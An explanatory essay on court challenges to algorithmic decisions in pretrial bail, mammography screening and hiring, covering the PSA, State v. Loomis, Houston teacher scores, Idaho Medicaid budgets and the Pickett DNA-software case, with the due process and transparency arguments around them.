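# Legal challenges to AI decision algorithms in bail, medical diagnosis and recruitment

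## How the algorithms work and which laws apply to them

A decision algorithm is software that turns data about a person into a score, ranking, classification or recommendation used in a decision about them. American courts use such software when deciding how to release defendants before trial, hospitals use it to read medical images, and employers use it to sort job applications. People affected by these decisions have gone to court over them. Some want to know the reasons, some want compensation for an error, and some want contestation, a real chance to challenge the decision and have it reconsidered.

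A disputed result usually involves two organisations, the developer that builds or sells the algorithm and the deployer (a court, hospital, insurer or employer) that uses it. Whether the deployer is part of the government heavily affects which of them a person can sue and under what law. Most of the litigation is American or European, and much of it is unfinished. A ruling that lets a lawsuit proceed often means only that the allegations, if true, could amount to a violation.

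### A defendant scored with the PSA

After an arrest in the United States, a defendant usually appears before a judge within a day or two, and the judge decides on release and its conditions. In many counties the judge also receives a risk score, which estimates how likely the defendant is to miss court or be arrested again, based on people with similar records. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a widely used tool for producing these scores. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use it statewide, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a page from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the initiative that supports the tool.

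The PSA uses nine factors, which cover age, the current charge and the criminal record, and involves no interview with the defendant. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Pretrial Readiness*, researchers built it in 2013 from 1.5 million cases but could use only about half, because in the rest the defendant had stayed in jail or the data were incomplete. Defendants who stayed in jail had no opportunity to miss court, so their cases cannot show whether they would have. To set the weights, the researchers ran logistic regressions, which estimate how strongly each factor is associated with an outcome, and then rounded the resulting odds ratios to make scoring easier, according to a fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019).

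Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old man for car theft while he has another charge pending. He has one misdemeanor conviction, has never been sentenced to incarceration, and missed one court hearing last year. The table scores him by the rules in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). A dash means the factor does not count towards that outcome.

| Factor | His record | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
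|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 22 | – | 2 | – |
| Current violent offence | No | – | – | 0 |
| Current violent offence and aged 20 or younger | No | – | – | 0 |
| Charge pending at arrest | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
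| Missed hearing in the past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed hearing longer ago | No | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| Total points | | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Reported result | | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | No flag |

The last row comes from a conversion table. For missing court, 3 and 4 points both become a score of 4, and for a new arrest, 7 and 8 points both become a score of 5. The prediction of violence is reported only as a flag, which appears at 4 or more points.

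If the pending charge were a clerical mistake, correcting it would lower the new-arrest total from 7 to 4 and the score from 5 to 3, but the score for missing court would stay at 4. A defendant one year older with the same record would score 4 for a new arrest. If the current charge were assault, two more points would trigger the violence flag. Anyone with the report can do this arithmetic, because Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires courts to print the result for every factor and forbids them to change the factors or points. By contrast, the weights in COMPAS, the proprietary assessment in the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*, are its developer's trade secret.

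A sample matrix from Calaveras County Superior Court and Probation Department in California lists people with a PSA new-arrest score of 5 as 55% likely to stay arrest-free. In *Evidence to Move Forward*, Lovins and Magnuson (2026) checked the PSA against 7,077 closed cases in Multnomah County, Oregon, and found that about 70% of people with that score stayed arrest-free. Definitions may explain part of the gap, since the Oregon study counted only new jail bookings, while the PSA's own definition also includes arrests by citation. Both percentages describe groups, and Lovins and Magnuson warn that the tool gives no actual probability for a single person. Its ability to rank people is also moderate. If one person who had a new arrest and one who did not are picked at random, the first has the higher score about 66% of the time.

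In addition to the developer's conversion table, a local grid sets thresholds by matching each pair of scores to a level of release. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* leaves the grid to a local team that usually includes judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and pretrial staff. The level it gives is a starting point, and the judge may depart from it. The guide excludes detention from the grid because eligibility for detention is a legal question that calls for a hearing. The same organisation's *Responsible Use of the PSA* adds that scores alone should not justify detaining anyone.

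Local practice has not always followed that guidance. Under New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2022), a 6 on either scale led to a preliminary recommendation of no release. In a framework from the City of New Orleans, the violence flag raises a defendant by one risk level, and the highest of the five levels leads to a detention hearing. Multnomah County judges use the scores to decide how closely an agency monitors a person after release, not whether to release or detain them. Monitoring ranges from no contact to weekly calls with a possible monthly visit. The judges never see the violence flag.

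Identical answers on the nine factors can therefore lead to a phone call in one county and a detention hearing in another. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments*, a statement by organisations that oppose these tools, calls the choice of a risk level for detention "fundamentally political and not empirically derived". Supporters of the PSA also leave the grid to local policy, but they think the scores help judges apply it consistently.

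### A patient's scan and an applicant's résumé

Suppose a woman has a screening mammogram and the hospital runs the images through a classifier. The classifier takes the images as input, sometimes with earlier images or her age. It is typically a neural network, a model with a very large number of internal weights that its developer has fitted to images with known diagnoses. It scores how suspicious the images look, and the hospital's system may show the radiologist that score, mark a region of an image or move the case up the reading queue. The patient cannot check the score against a short table of factors and points.

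The threshold here is the number above which the software flags an image. Developers commonly set it during testing, and some products let the hospital adjust it. A lower threshold catches more cancers but also leads to more healthy women being called back. A radiologist usually then reads the images and decides whether to order further tests. This is human review, in which a person examines the software's output and has the authority to depart from it.

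Recruitment software compares an applicant's résumé, and often their answers to screening questions, with the job description or with a model of earlier successful candidates. It then produces a match score or a ranked list. If the developer trained the model of earlier candidates on past hiring decisions, it will tend to reproduce the preferences behind those decisions.

The employer may set a minimum score or no formal threshold. A recruiter who receives 400 applications and opens the top 30 has in effect set the cut-off at rank 30, even if the software labelled nobody as rejected. Sometimes the system sends the rejection itself and no human acts on the file. European data protection law calls this a solely automated decision, that is, one made without meaningful human involvement that has a legal or similarly serious effect.

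### Two ways of counting false alarms

Disputes about accuracy often depend on two percentages that are easy to confuse. The false positive rate is the share of people flagged among those who do not have the predicted outcome. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who turn out to have the outcome. An algorithm can do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

Suppose that 10,000 people take a test for a disease that 1% of them have. The test has 90% sensitivity, so it detects 90 of the 100 sick people. It also has 90% specificity, so it correctly clears 90% of the 9,900 healthy people and wrongly flags the other 990. The false positive rate is 990 out of 9,900, or 10%. But the test has flagged 1,080 people in all and only 90 of them are sick, so the positive predictive value is about 8%. As a formula:

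positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The result depends on how common the disease is. If 10% of the same group had the disease, half of the same test's positive results would be correct. A developer's accuracy figures from a clinic where the disease is common may therefore be a poor guide to how often a positive result is correct in general screening.

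The PSA's violence flag shows the same effect with real data. In Multnomah County, 10.1% of the 485 people flagged had a new arrest for violence (the flag's positive predictive value), against 5.8% of the 6,592 people without the flag. These figures imply a false positive rate of only about 6.6%, because both the flag and violence were rare. They also imply that the flag identified roughly one in nine of those later arrested for a violent offence. Lovins and Magnuson judged the flag little better than chance at telling individuals apart and supported the county's decision to withhold it from judges.

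Figures like these are rarely available for hiring. An employer can see how the people it hired perform, but not how those it rejected would have performed, so it cannot directly count the good candidates the software ranked too low.

### Due process and government decisions

Defendants can bring a procedural due process claim, which most patients and job applicants cannot. Under the Fifth Amendment, the federal government must give people notice and a fair chance to be heard before taking their liberty or property, and the Fourteenth Amendment places the same duty on the states. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, Justice Powell (1976) described procedural due process as a constraint on "governmental decisions", which private hospitals and employers do not ordinarily make, even when their decisions have serious consequences for the person.

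Constitutional duties depend on the deployer's status, so they do not exactly follow the division between courts, medicine and work. A public hospital or a state benefits agency has these duties, but a private insurer does not. Even against a government body, a person must show an interest in liberty or property. Someone whose benefits the state cuts off can usually show one, while someone who merely hoped for a government job usually cannot.

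*Mathews* sets the general test for how much process the government owes. George Eldridge had received federal disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, gathered reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him that it thought his disability had ended, giving its reasons. He disputed this in writing and lost. Instead of asking for reconsideration, he sued, arguing that the Constitution entitled him to an evidentiary hearing before the payments stopped. He relied on *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which held that welfare recipients must have such a hearing, before an impartial decision-maker who states the reason for the decision and the evidence behind it.

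The Supreme Court ruled against Eldridge. Courts, it held, must generally weigh three factors:

- the private interest that the official action affects;
- the risk of an erroneous deprivation under the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional or substitute safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

On the private interest, Powell acknowledged that a recipient whose benefits were wrongly stopped might wait more than a year for a final decision, but noted that a recipient who won would receive back payments and that disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on financial need. On the risk of error, he reasoned that these decisions rest mostly on written medical reports, so a live hearing would add less than it does where a witness's honesty is in doubt. Eldridge could also see his file, reply to it and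 have a full hearing later, and Powell found these protections sufficient.

For a defendant with a risk score, the private interest is physical liberty, which back payments cannot restore. The risk of error includes both wrong entries in the criminal record and scores that predict behavior poorly. Possible safeguards could range from a cheap copy of the score sheet to costly expert testimony, and the court has to weigh them against the work of processing many arrests quickly. Powell also wrote that the rules should fit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". That makes an algorithm's overall error rate relevant to the constitutional question, without settling how much error is acceptable.

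### The law that reaches private deployers

Most patients and job applicants have to rely on other laws. Contract law mainly helps those who already have an agreement with the organization using the algorithm, such as an insurance policy. Other claims rest on anti-discrimination statutes, negligence and product liability law, or data protection law. Several of these laws also apply to public bodies.

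Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. In American employment law, the claimant normally has to prove that the characteristic motivated the decision. An employer setting its software to rank women lower would be a clear example of disparate treatment.

Disparate impact does not require a discriminatory motive. It covers a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. If a ranking system screens out far more older applicants than younger ones, the parties then argue over whether its criteria relate to the job and whether a less harmful method would have worked as well.

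Courts judge negligence against the standard of care, which is the conduct expected of a reasonably competent professional. Missing a tumour does not by itself make a radiologist negligent. The patient must show that a competent radiologist would have acted differently, whether by heeding the software's flag or by overriding the software, and that the failure to do so caused the injury.

Product liability law makes a maker or seller responsible for harm caused by a defective product, in some claims without proof of carelessness. These claims therefore depend on what counts as a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), Judge Krause used an influential American definition that software does not clearly fit: tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption, or something distributed and used in a sufficiently similar way.

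Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. A deployer that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. The article binds companies and most public bodies, but separate European rules govern police and criminal courts. Article 22 applies alongside the EU AI Act, which places duties on developers and deployers before any decision is made.

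## The view that people must be able to see and contest the method

A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who cannot find out how the software reached it. Several legal scholars and ethicists therefore argue that the person must also get access to the method. In the strictest version of this view, anyone who cannot provide that access should not use the algorithm for serious decisions. American courts have accepted parts of the argument in cases about teachers' jobs, disability benefits and DNA evidence.

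### Rules that nobody adopted

Citron (2008) argued in *Technological Due Process* that automation damages both of the procedures by which American administrative agencies make and apply rules. An agency makes general rules in public, where anyone can comment, and then applies them to individuals, who get notice and a hearing. Each procedure makes up for gaps in the other, and both depend on the agency stating its reasons.

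Citron thought that programmers inevitably alter rules when they turn them into code, in ways that the public, elected officials and courts cannot review. Suppose a regulation lets a caseworker excuse a missed appointment for good cause, but the programmer includes a field for missed appointments and none for excuses. The software then applies a harsher rule than the one the agency adopted, and the public never had a chance to object to it.

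A later hearing may not catch the problem, because a notice that gives only the result leaves the person with nothing specific to dispute and, Citron wrote, hearing officers tend to presume the computer is infallible. She also criticised the *Mathews* balancing test. Working out a system's logic is a large one-off cost, while the benefit builds up slowly over all the wrong decisions it allows the agency to correct, so a court looking at one person's case can easily conclude that the work is not worth it. Beyond disclosure, she proposed an inquisitorial form of quality control, in which officials would do some of the scrutiny that opposing parties would otherwise do in a hearing.

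### Trade secrets and diagnoses

The obstacle in criminal cases is often trade secrecy, which developers cite when they refuse to tell defendants how their tools work (Wexler, *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, 2018). Companies that sue each other routinely exchange such secrets under protective orders, which limit who may see the material and for what purpose. Wexler argued that a special privilege for trade secrets in criminal cases is harmful, unnecessary and without historical basis. According to Wexler's CV (2025), members of Congress have twice proposed writing her position into law through the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act.

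In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argued for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, that would also cover decisions usually made by private companies, such as loans. This right would supplement rules set in advance for AI systems, since most American proposals dealt only with the system as a whole.

*The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (Ploug and Holm, 2020) lists what a patient needs to know to dispute a diagnosis: how the system uses data, what biases it may have, how accurate it is, and how the work is divided between the software and the clinicians. In *Right to Contest AI Diagnostics*, Ploug and Holm argued that this right should determine how much transparency the law requires. A woman called back after a mammogram might want to know whether the developer tested the system on women of her age, how often its flags are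 wrong, and whether the radiologist examined the images before seeing the score. She has little use for a neural network's internal weights.

Holm (2024) added rights to a second opinion and to care without any AI. A reply, *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020), accepted the right to refuse AI but not the argument that this right protects a patient's rational interests. That argument would require someone to judge whether each patient's ideology or religion was a good enough reason to refuse.

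### What reasons are for

Giving reasons for a score can expose errors in it. A defendant who sees that his score includes a pending charge can reply that the prosecutor dropped it last month. To do this, he needs to see his own data and enough of the calculation to tell how the mistake affected his score.

Having to give reasons also disciplines the decision-maker. An official who must write down the grounds for a decision needs to have grounds, and other people can hold the official to them in the next case. This can work even if the person affected never reads the reasons, because an auditor or a higher court may examine them more closely than that person would.

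Finally, giving reasons shows respect for the person. The government owes anyone it locks up an explanation they can understand, even if the explanation will change nothing. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), the Supreme Court said that procedural due process should reduce mistakes and also make people feel that the government has treated them fairly.

The goals of accuracy and respect can conflict. A confidential audit might find more errors than many individual hearings would, but tell the affected people nothing. A clear, courteous letter might satisfy the person who receives it while leaving a programming fault hidden. Giving up individual explanations in return for better testing should be acceptable to someone who cares only about accuracy, but not to someone who cares about respect.

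### A death sentence and a secret report

The constitutional argument often starts from *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), a death penalty case. A Florida jury convicted Daniel Gardner of murder and recommended life imprisonment. The judge sentenced him to death instead, relying partly on a pre-sentence report with a confidential section that the defence had not seen. The Supreme Court set the death sentence aside. Justice Stevens's lead opinion found a denial of due process because the sentence rested in part on information that Gardner "had no opportunity to deny or explain". Florida had argued that judges could be trusted to use such reports responsibly. Stevens replied that this wrongly treated the defence lawyer's part in weighing the facts as superfluous.

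A defendant who applies *Gardner* to a risk score has to argue that the score is also information against him, and that he cannot deny or explain it without knowing how the software produced it. The reach of *Gardner* is open to dispute because it concerned the death penalty, and because in *Williams v. New York* (1949) the US Supreme Court had let a judge rely on information that the defendant could not test by cross-examination. The defendant also may not need to know how the software works if he can see and correct the data that went into the score, as the Wisconsin court thought when it allowed the use of COMPAS in *State v. Loomis*.

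### Houston's teacher scores

Between 2011 and 2015, Houston's school district used software from a private company, SAS, to help rate many of its teachers. The software compared the test-score growth of a teacher's students with the state average. In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing a contract, and it set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The teachers' union and individual teachers sued.

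In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion*, the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas (2017) found that teachers could not check their scores. SAS kept its code secret even from the district, which did not audit the results. The teachers' expert witness had far more access than any teacher would get and still could not reproduce the scores. The district would not promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because that meant paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, which could change other teachers' results.

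The Houston court relied on a 1982 appeal by two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and the appeal court held that this violated due process. The Houston judge thought that teachers likewise had to be able to test their scores. He also rejected the district's defence that a score was only one factor, because the district had a policy of removing teachers with low scores.

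The judge ruled that the due process claim could go to trial and dismissed the teachers' other claims. The teachers had argued, among other things, that the scores measured teaching too poorly to be a rational basis for decisions, but the judge wrote that the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". The surviving claim was therefore about whether SAS had calculated the scores correctly by its own method, not whether the method was a good one.

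The judge wrote that the proper remedy in such a case is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone. The district settled without a trial. According to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national teachers' union, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge them. It also paid $237,000 towards legal costs.

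The reasoning applies fairly well to bail where a court uses a score with secret weights, since a defendant's physical liberty matters at least as much as a job. A defendant scored with the PSA would have little to complain about on this reasoning, because he can redo the arithmetic from the printed report. A judge who is free to ignore a score is also in a different position from a Houston hearing officer, but a local grid that sends everyone with a certain score to a detention hearing is closer to Houston's policy.

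### Disability budgets in Idaho

Idaho pays for home and community care for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. An assessor records how much help each person needs, and software converts the answers into an annual budget. For one woman, the software started from $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation and then made further adjustments. The complaint in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, published by ACLU of Idaho (2019), alleged that the state had cut some budgets by as much as 42% without explanation. The state called its reasons trade secrets, according to the case page of ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represents the participants.

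An early court order made the state hand over documents behind the budgets, and the formula turned out to rest on poor data. The state started with 3,512 records, one of which listed a budget of $24 million for one person, and the software could use only 733. The state's programme manager estimated that about 15% of participants might need more than the formula gave them. Earlier, when staff could reconsider budgets, they had raised 62% of those they reviewed. The state knew it should recalculate the formula every year and had not done so. The manager testified that lawyers had advised against any testing during the lawsuit.

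In its *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), the US District Court for the District of Idaho held that the formula was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily, in violation of due process. The appeal process was also inadequate. Participants could look at the assessor's scoring booklet but could not copy it or use it at a hearing, because its publisher feared losing sales. Applying *Mathews*, Judge Winmill decided that the risk of error outweighed the harm to the publisher, which a protective order could reduce. He gave the state 90 days to submit plans to:

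- let participants see the relevant parts of the booklet and use them in appeals;
- find a suitable representative for each participant before confirming a cut;
- define the vague "health and safety" standard that decided many appeals;
- improve the formula and test it regularly.

The requirement for a representative helps people who could not understand the disclosed information on their own. One service coordinator told the court that most of her clients could not even read the notice of their budget, so a right based on disclosure alone would do little for them.

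The case is more useful for bail than Houston's because the judge examined whether the formula worked. But part of his evidence came from staff who had reviewed budgets and found them too low. Bail courts have no comparable evidence about the defendants they keep in jail, because no one can observe what those defendants would have done if released. The duty to test the formula and clear standards for departing from its result are easier to apply to bail.

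The remedy has been slow. In a settlement approved in 2017, the state promised a new budget system, but the publisher of the assessment it chose would not let participants see the manual. A federal magistrate judge ruled that the state could not withhold the manual throughout the process, as ACLU of Idaho (2023) reported, and the publisher then stopped working with Idaho. In a *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Idaho held the state in contempt for missing its deadline. The judge thought the choice of assessment was reasonable but blamed the state for separately deciding to postpone the change. The new system was still not in place in November 2025. A right to see the method can leave a government with no supplier willing to accept the terms, and in Idaho it kept the old formula in use for years, with temporary protections for participants.

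### Source code in a New Jersey murder case

In April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested Corey Pickett nearby. Some of the DNA from the guns and a ski mask was too sparse or mixed for standard analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics. The company's program, TrueAllele, compares how well the suspect's DNA would explain the data with how well a stranger's would. The program linked Pickett to a revolver and the mask.

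Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code so they could challenge the program's reliability before a jury heard the results. Cybergenetics offered a supervised viewing that allowed only handwritten notes and carried an automatic $1 million penalty for a breach. Its co-founder, Mark Perlin, estimated that reading all 170,000 lines would take eight and a half years. The trial judge refused fuller access.

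In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, reversed that decision. Under the ruling, defendants facing new DNA software of this kind may obtain the code, along with test records, bug reports and change logs, if they show a particular need and accept a protective order. The court found that Pickett had shown such a need and sent the case back. It did not decide whether TrueAllele was reliable or whether Pickett was guilty. Prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, according to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021).

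Eighteen other courts had refused requests for independent review of TrueAllele's code, but the New Jersey judges gave those rulings little weight because those courts had relied heavily on Perlin's testimony and on studies that were not independent of the company.

*Pickett* applies to bail least directly, because it concerns scientific evidence for a criminal trial and draws on New Jersey's unusually broad rules for sharing evidence with the defence. Nobody can review a large program in the day or two before a first appearance. A public defender's office could instead challenge a bail algorithm once on behalf of many clients, which would also address Citron's point about costs. A review that takes years would be much easier to justify for software that affects thousands of people than for a single hearing.

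### Doubts about what disclosure achieves

Critics object that a defendant may learn little from code. The evidence in *Pickett* is mixed. Experts who examined FST, a DNA program that New York City had used in thousands of prosecutions, found an undocumented step that removed some data from the calculation. The city's medical examiner announced that it would phase the program out. For a rival program, STRmix, however, the court acknowledged that testing had found the errors before anyone read the code. STRmix (2021) also complained that several briefs in the case had misdescribed its software. Reading code can therefore find faults that testing has missed, but testing is sometimes faster and doesn't require access to the code.

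Code is even less informative when the software is a neural network, because its behaviour depends mostly on its weights. A defendant assessed with the PSA already has the whole formula, but the formula does not show whether the score predicts well for people like him or whether the local grid is sensible. This objection counts against demands for code alone, but it has less force against disclosure like that in *Pickett*, which included test results and records of known faults, or against the information Ploug and Holm want for patients. Ploug and Holm themselves argued in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (2025) that current ideas of explainability do not serve patients' interests. Much therefore depends on whether explanation techniques can give people information they can use, and on how much European law requires after the ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

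In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq considered whether such a right could rest on accuracy across the population, on people's interest in taking part and getting reasons, on the claim that machines do not reason properly about individuals, or on harm to others. He concluded that none of these supports a general right, partly because human decisions are often opaque too. He preferred a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", with the government responsible for designing and checking the system so that it meets standards of due process, privacy and non-discrimination. In *Automation Rights* (2024), Lobel similarly criticised laws that require a human in the loop despite evidence that automation works well in many high-stakes fields.

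People can have a right to contest the method without having a right to a human decision. Software that let the Houston teachers check their scores could have given them what they asked for, though someone still has to hear a challenge. If the only aim is to reduce errors, Huq's argument is a serious one, because testing an algorithm on thousands of past cases may prevent more mistakes than letting each person argue. Supporters can answer that individual challenges also uncover faults that affect everyone, as Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out and as happened in Idaho. Even a well-tested algorithm will give a man the wrong score if his file contains somebody else's conviction, and he may be the only person able to notice.

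## The view that existing law is enough when an algorithm only advises

A second view is that existing law gives enough protection if a judge, doctor or recruiter makes the decision and remains responsible for it. On this view, the algorithm supplies one more piece of information, and the rules that govern the decision also cover its use. For example, a defendant whose file contains somebody else's conviction can tell the judge, who can ignore the algorithm's score.

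People who make serious decisions have always relied on opinions they could not fully check. A judge reads a probation officer's impression of a defendant, a doctor phones a specialist, and a recruiter calls a former manager. Courts rarely examine how these advisers reached their opinions. They consider whether the judge gave lawful reasons, whether the doctor met the standard of care and whether the employer discriminated. Supporters of this view would apply the same tests when the advice comes from software. They can add that special burdens on software might drive decision-makers back to intuition, which has no listed factors or measured error rate.

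The view depends on the person in charge weighing the advice, and researchers disagree about how often that happens. It fits less well when a recruiter opens only the highest-ranked applications, because the recruiter then exercises no judgement about the rest. Workday, a developer of hiring software, has nonetheless argued in its defence in court that its customers make the hiring decisions. The best-known judicial statement of the view is in *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin criminal sentencing case.

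### Eric Loomis's sentence

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis said he had driven it only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and to operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three charges, but under the plea agreement the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

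The pre-sentence report included an assessment from COMPAS, Northpointe's tool, which draws on a defendant's criminal file and an interview. Its risk section gives scores from one to ten for pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone.

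The prosecutor cited them as a factor in the sentence anyway, and the judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. The two sentences totaled six years in confinement and five under supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half years.

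Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the judge did not know how COMPAS compared Loomis with other people, or even whether those people came from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge said he had used the scores to corroborate his own findings and would have imposed the same sentence without them. Loomis appealed, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against him without a dissent. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

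### Three due process arguments

Loomis argued first that he could not tell whether the judge had sentenced him on accurate information, because Northpointe kept its method secret. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Bradley (2016) agreed that defendants have a right to accurate information and to check the pre-sentence report. Wisconsin's court of appeals had already extended the reasoning of *Gardner v. Florida*, a death penalty case about a secret report, to lesser sentences. But Bradley found the comparison with *Gardner* "imperfect", because Loomis and the judge had the same COMPAS report. It listed 21 questions with his answers, including 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. Loomis could correct any wrong answer and argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong, but he could not find out how much each answer counted.

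Second, he argued that a score based on groups denied him an individual sentence. This problem is real. Wisconsin's corrections department explained that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and past failures under supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even without a violent offence. The department expected its staff to disagree with the assessment in about 10% of cases. Bradley wrote that a sentence decided by the score alone would raise due process problems, but that considering the score with other evidence gives the judge a fuller picture of the defendant.

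Finally, Loomis objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. He thought that being male might raise the score, while the state said the software compared men with men and women with women. Bradley held that using sex made the predictions more accurate for both men and women, and that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on it. He had not claimed a violation of equal protection, so the court left that question open. This part of the ruling is hard to defend on the court's own terms, because the justices approved the use of sex without knowing how the software used it.

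### What the judge may do with the score

Bradley allowed judges to consider COMPAS when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community, and setting the terms of probation. She barred them from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and from treating the scores as the deciding factor in whether supervision in the community would work. She also required judges to explain what other factors independently support the sentence.

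Every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must state these limits and carry a written warning. Bradley first set out four cautions about accuracy:

- Northpointe has refused to disclose how COMPAS weighs factors or calculates scores.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study checking it on Wisconsin's population.
- Some studies have raised the question whether it disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high risk.
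- The people who run such tools must keep monitoring and adjusting them as populations change.

The final wording of the required warning combines the second and fourth of these cautions and adds two more, for a total of five. It tells judges that the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals, and that Northpointe designed COMPAS for corrections officials deciding on treatment, supervision and parole.

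The judge who sentenced Loomis had seen the limits in the pre-sentence report but not these cautions. Bradley upheld the sentence because she found that the judge had given the scores little or no weight.

Two justices wrote separately. Chief Justice Roggensack worried that the majority had used "consider" and "rely" as if they meant the same thing. In her reading, a judge may weigh a COMPAS score along with other factors, but relying on it for the sentence would violate due process. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to state on the record what they saw as the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the case. She also reported that the justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. The majority had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief, although, she wrote, "the court needed all the help it could get."

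Loomis challenged only the use of risk scores at sentencing, so the case did not decide whether a court may use them for bail. Risk scores are in one way better suited to bail, because a bail decision is mostly about the future behaviour they try to predict, whereas a sentence also punishes past conduct, which a prediction cannot measure. But a bail judge is dealing with someone whom no court has convicted of the charge, usually at short notice and without a full pre-sentence report, so the judge may have little else to weigh against the score.

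### Whether a warning can make up for a secret method

Critics thought the court's remedy would not solve the problem it had recognised. In *Algorithmic Injustice* (2016), Katherine Freeman argued that the ruling failed to protect due process because defendants still could not examine how COMPAS reached its scores. In a 2016 commentary, Citron doubted that warnings would overcome people's trust in computers. An unsigned comment in the Harvard Law Review, *State v. Loomis* (2017), added that judges cannot learn from the warning how strong the criticisms of COMPAS are, are poorly placed to evaluate such tools, and are under pressure to use them.

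Suppose a judge is dealing with a black defendant who has a COMPAS score of 8, and reads a warning that some studies have questioned how COMPAS classifies minority offenders. The judge might treat the 8 as a 7 or a 4, or disregard it. The warning gives no reason to prefer any of these options, and the defence lawyer cannot supply one without knowing how the software produced the score.

The best reply starts with Bradley's point that many decisions about treatment and supervision had previously rested on a judge's intuition or an officer's standard practice. Nobody can inspect how a judge weighs the factors either, but an appeal court can inspect the judge's explanation, and under *Loomis* that explanation must support the sentence without the score. Loomis's own lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. On this argument, the secrecy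 did Loomis no harm that a court could put right, because the result had a lawful basis that he could see and contest.

This reply is convincing when the score changes nothing, but less so when the score tips a close decision, which is when a court would find it most useful. The judge may sincerely say afterwards that the sentence would have been the same, and no one can check. The supposedly independent grounds may also overlap with the score. COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, and Loomis's judge cited his criminal history as a separate reason. A judge who sees a long record and then a high score may think that two sources agree, when the score is largely calculated from the record.

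Testing the score could help even if its weights are not disclosed. A study of Wisconsin defendants would show how often people who scored 8 reoffended, and Abrahamson's rule would require the judge to explain what he concluded from that result. The critics therefore have a strong case against relying on a warning alone, but they have not shown that every advisory use of a score with undisclosed weights is unfair.

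### Indiana's rule for high and low scores

Indiana's Supreme Court had taken a more welcoming approach six years before *Loomis*. Anthony Malenchik had pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted being a habitual offender. At sentencing the judge considered a screening test for substance abuse and Malenchik's result on the LSI-R, a survey of risks and needs. That result placed him in a high category, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *The IBA's Criminal Justice and Appellate Sections File Amicus Brief on Sentencing*. The judge sentenced him to six years, with two suspended.

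Justice Dickson (2010), in *Malenchik v. State*, held that judges should consider offender assessment scores where possible, as a supplement to their own evaluation. A judge could not treat a score as an aggravating or mitigating circumstance or use it to set the total length of the sentence, but could use it to help decide whether to suspend all or part of the sentence, how to design probation and whether to send the person to a treatment programme.

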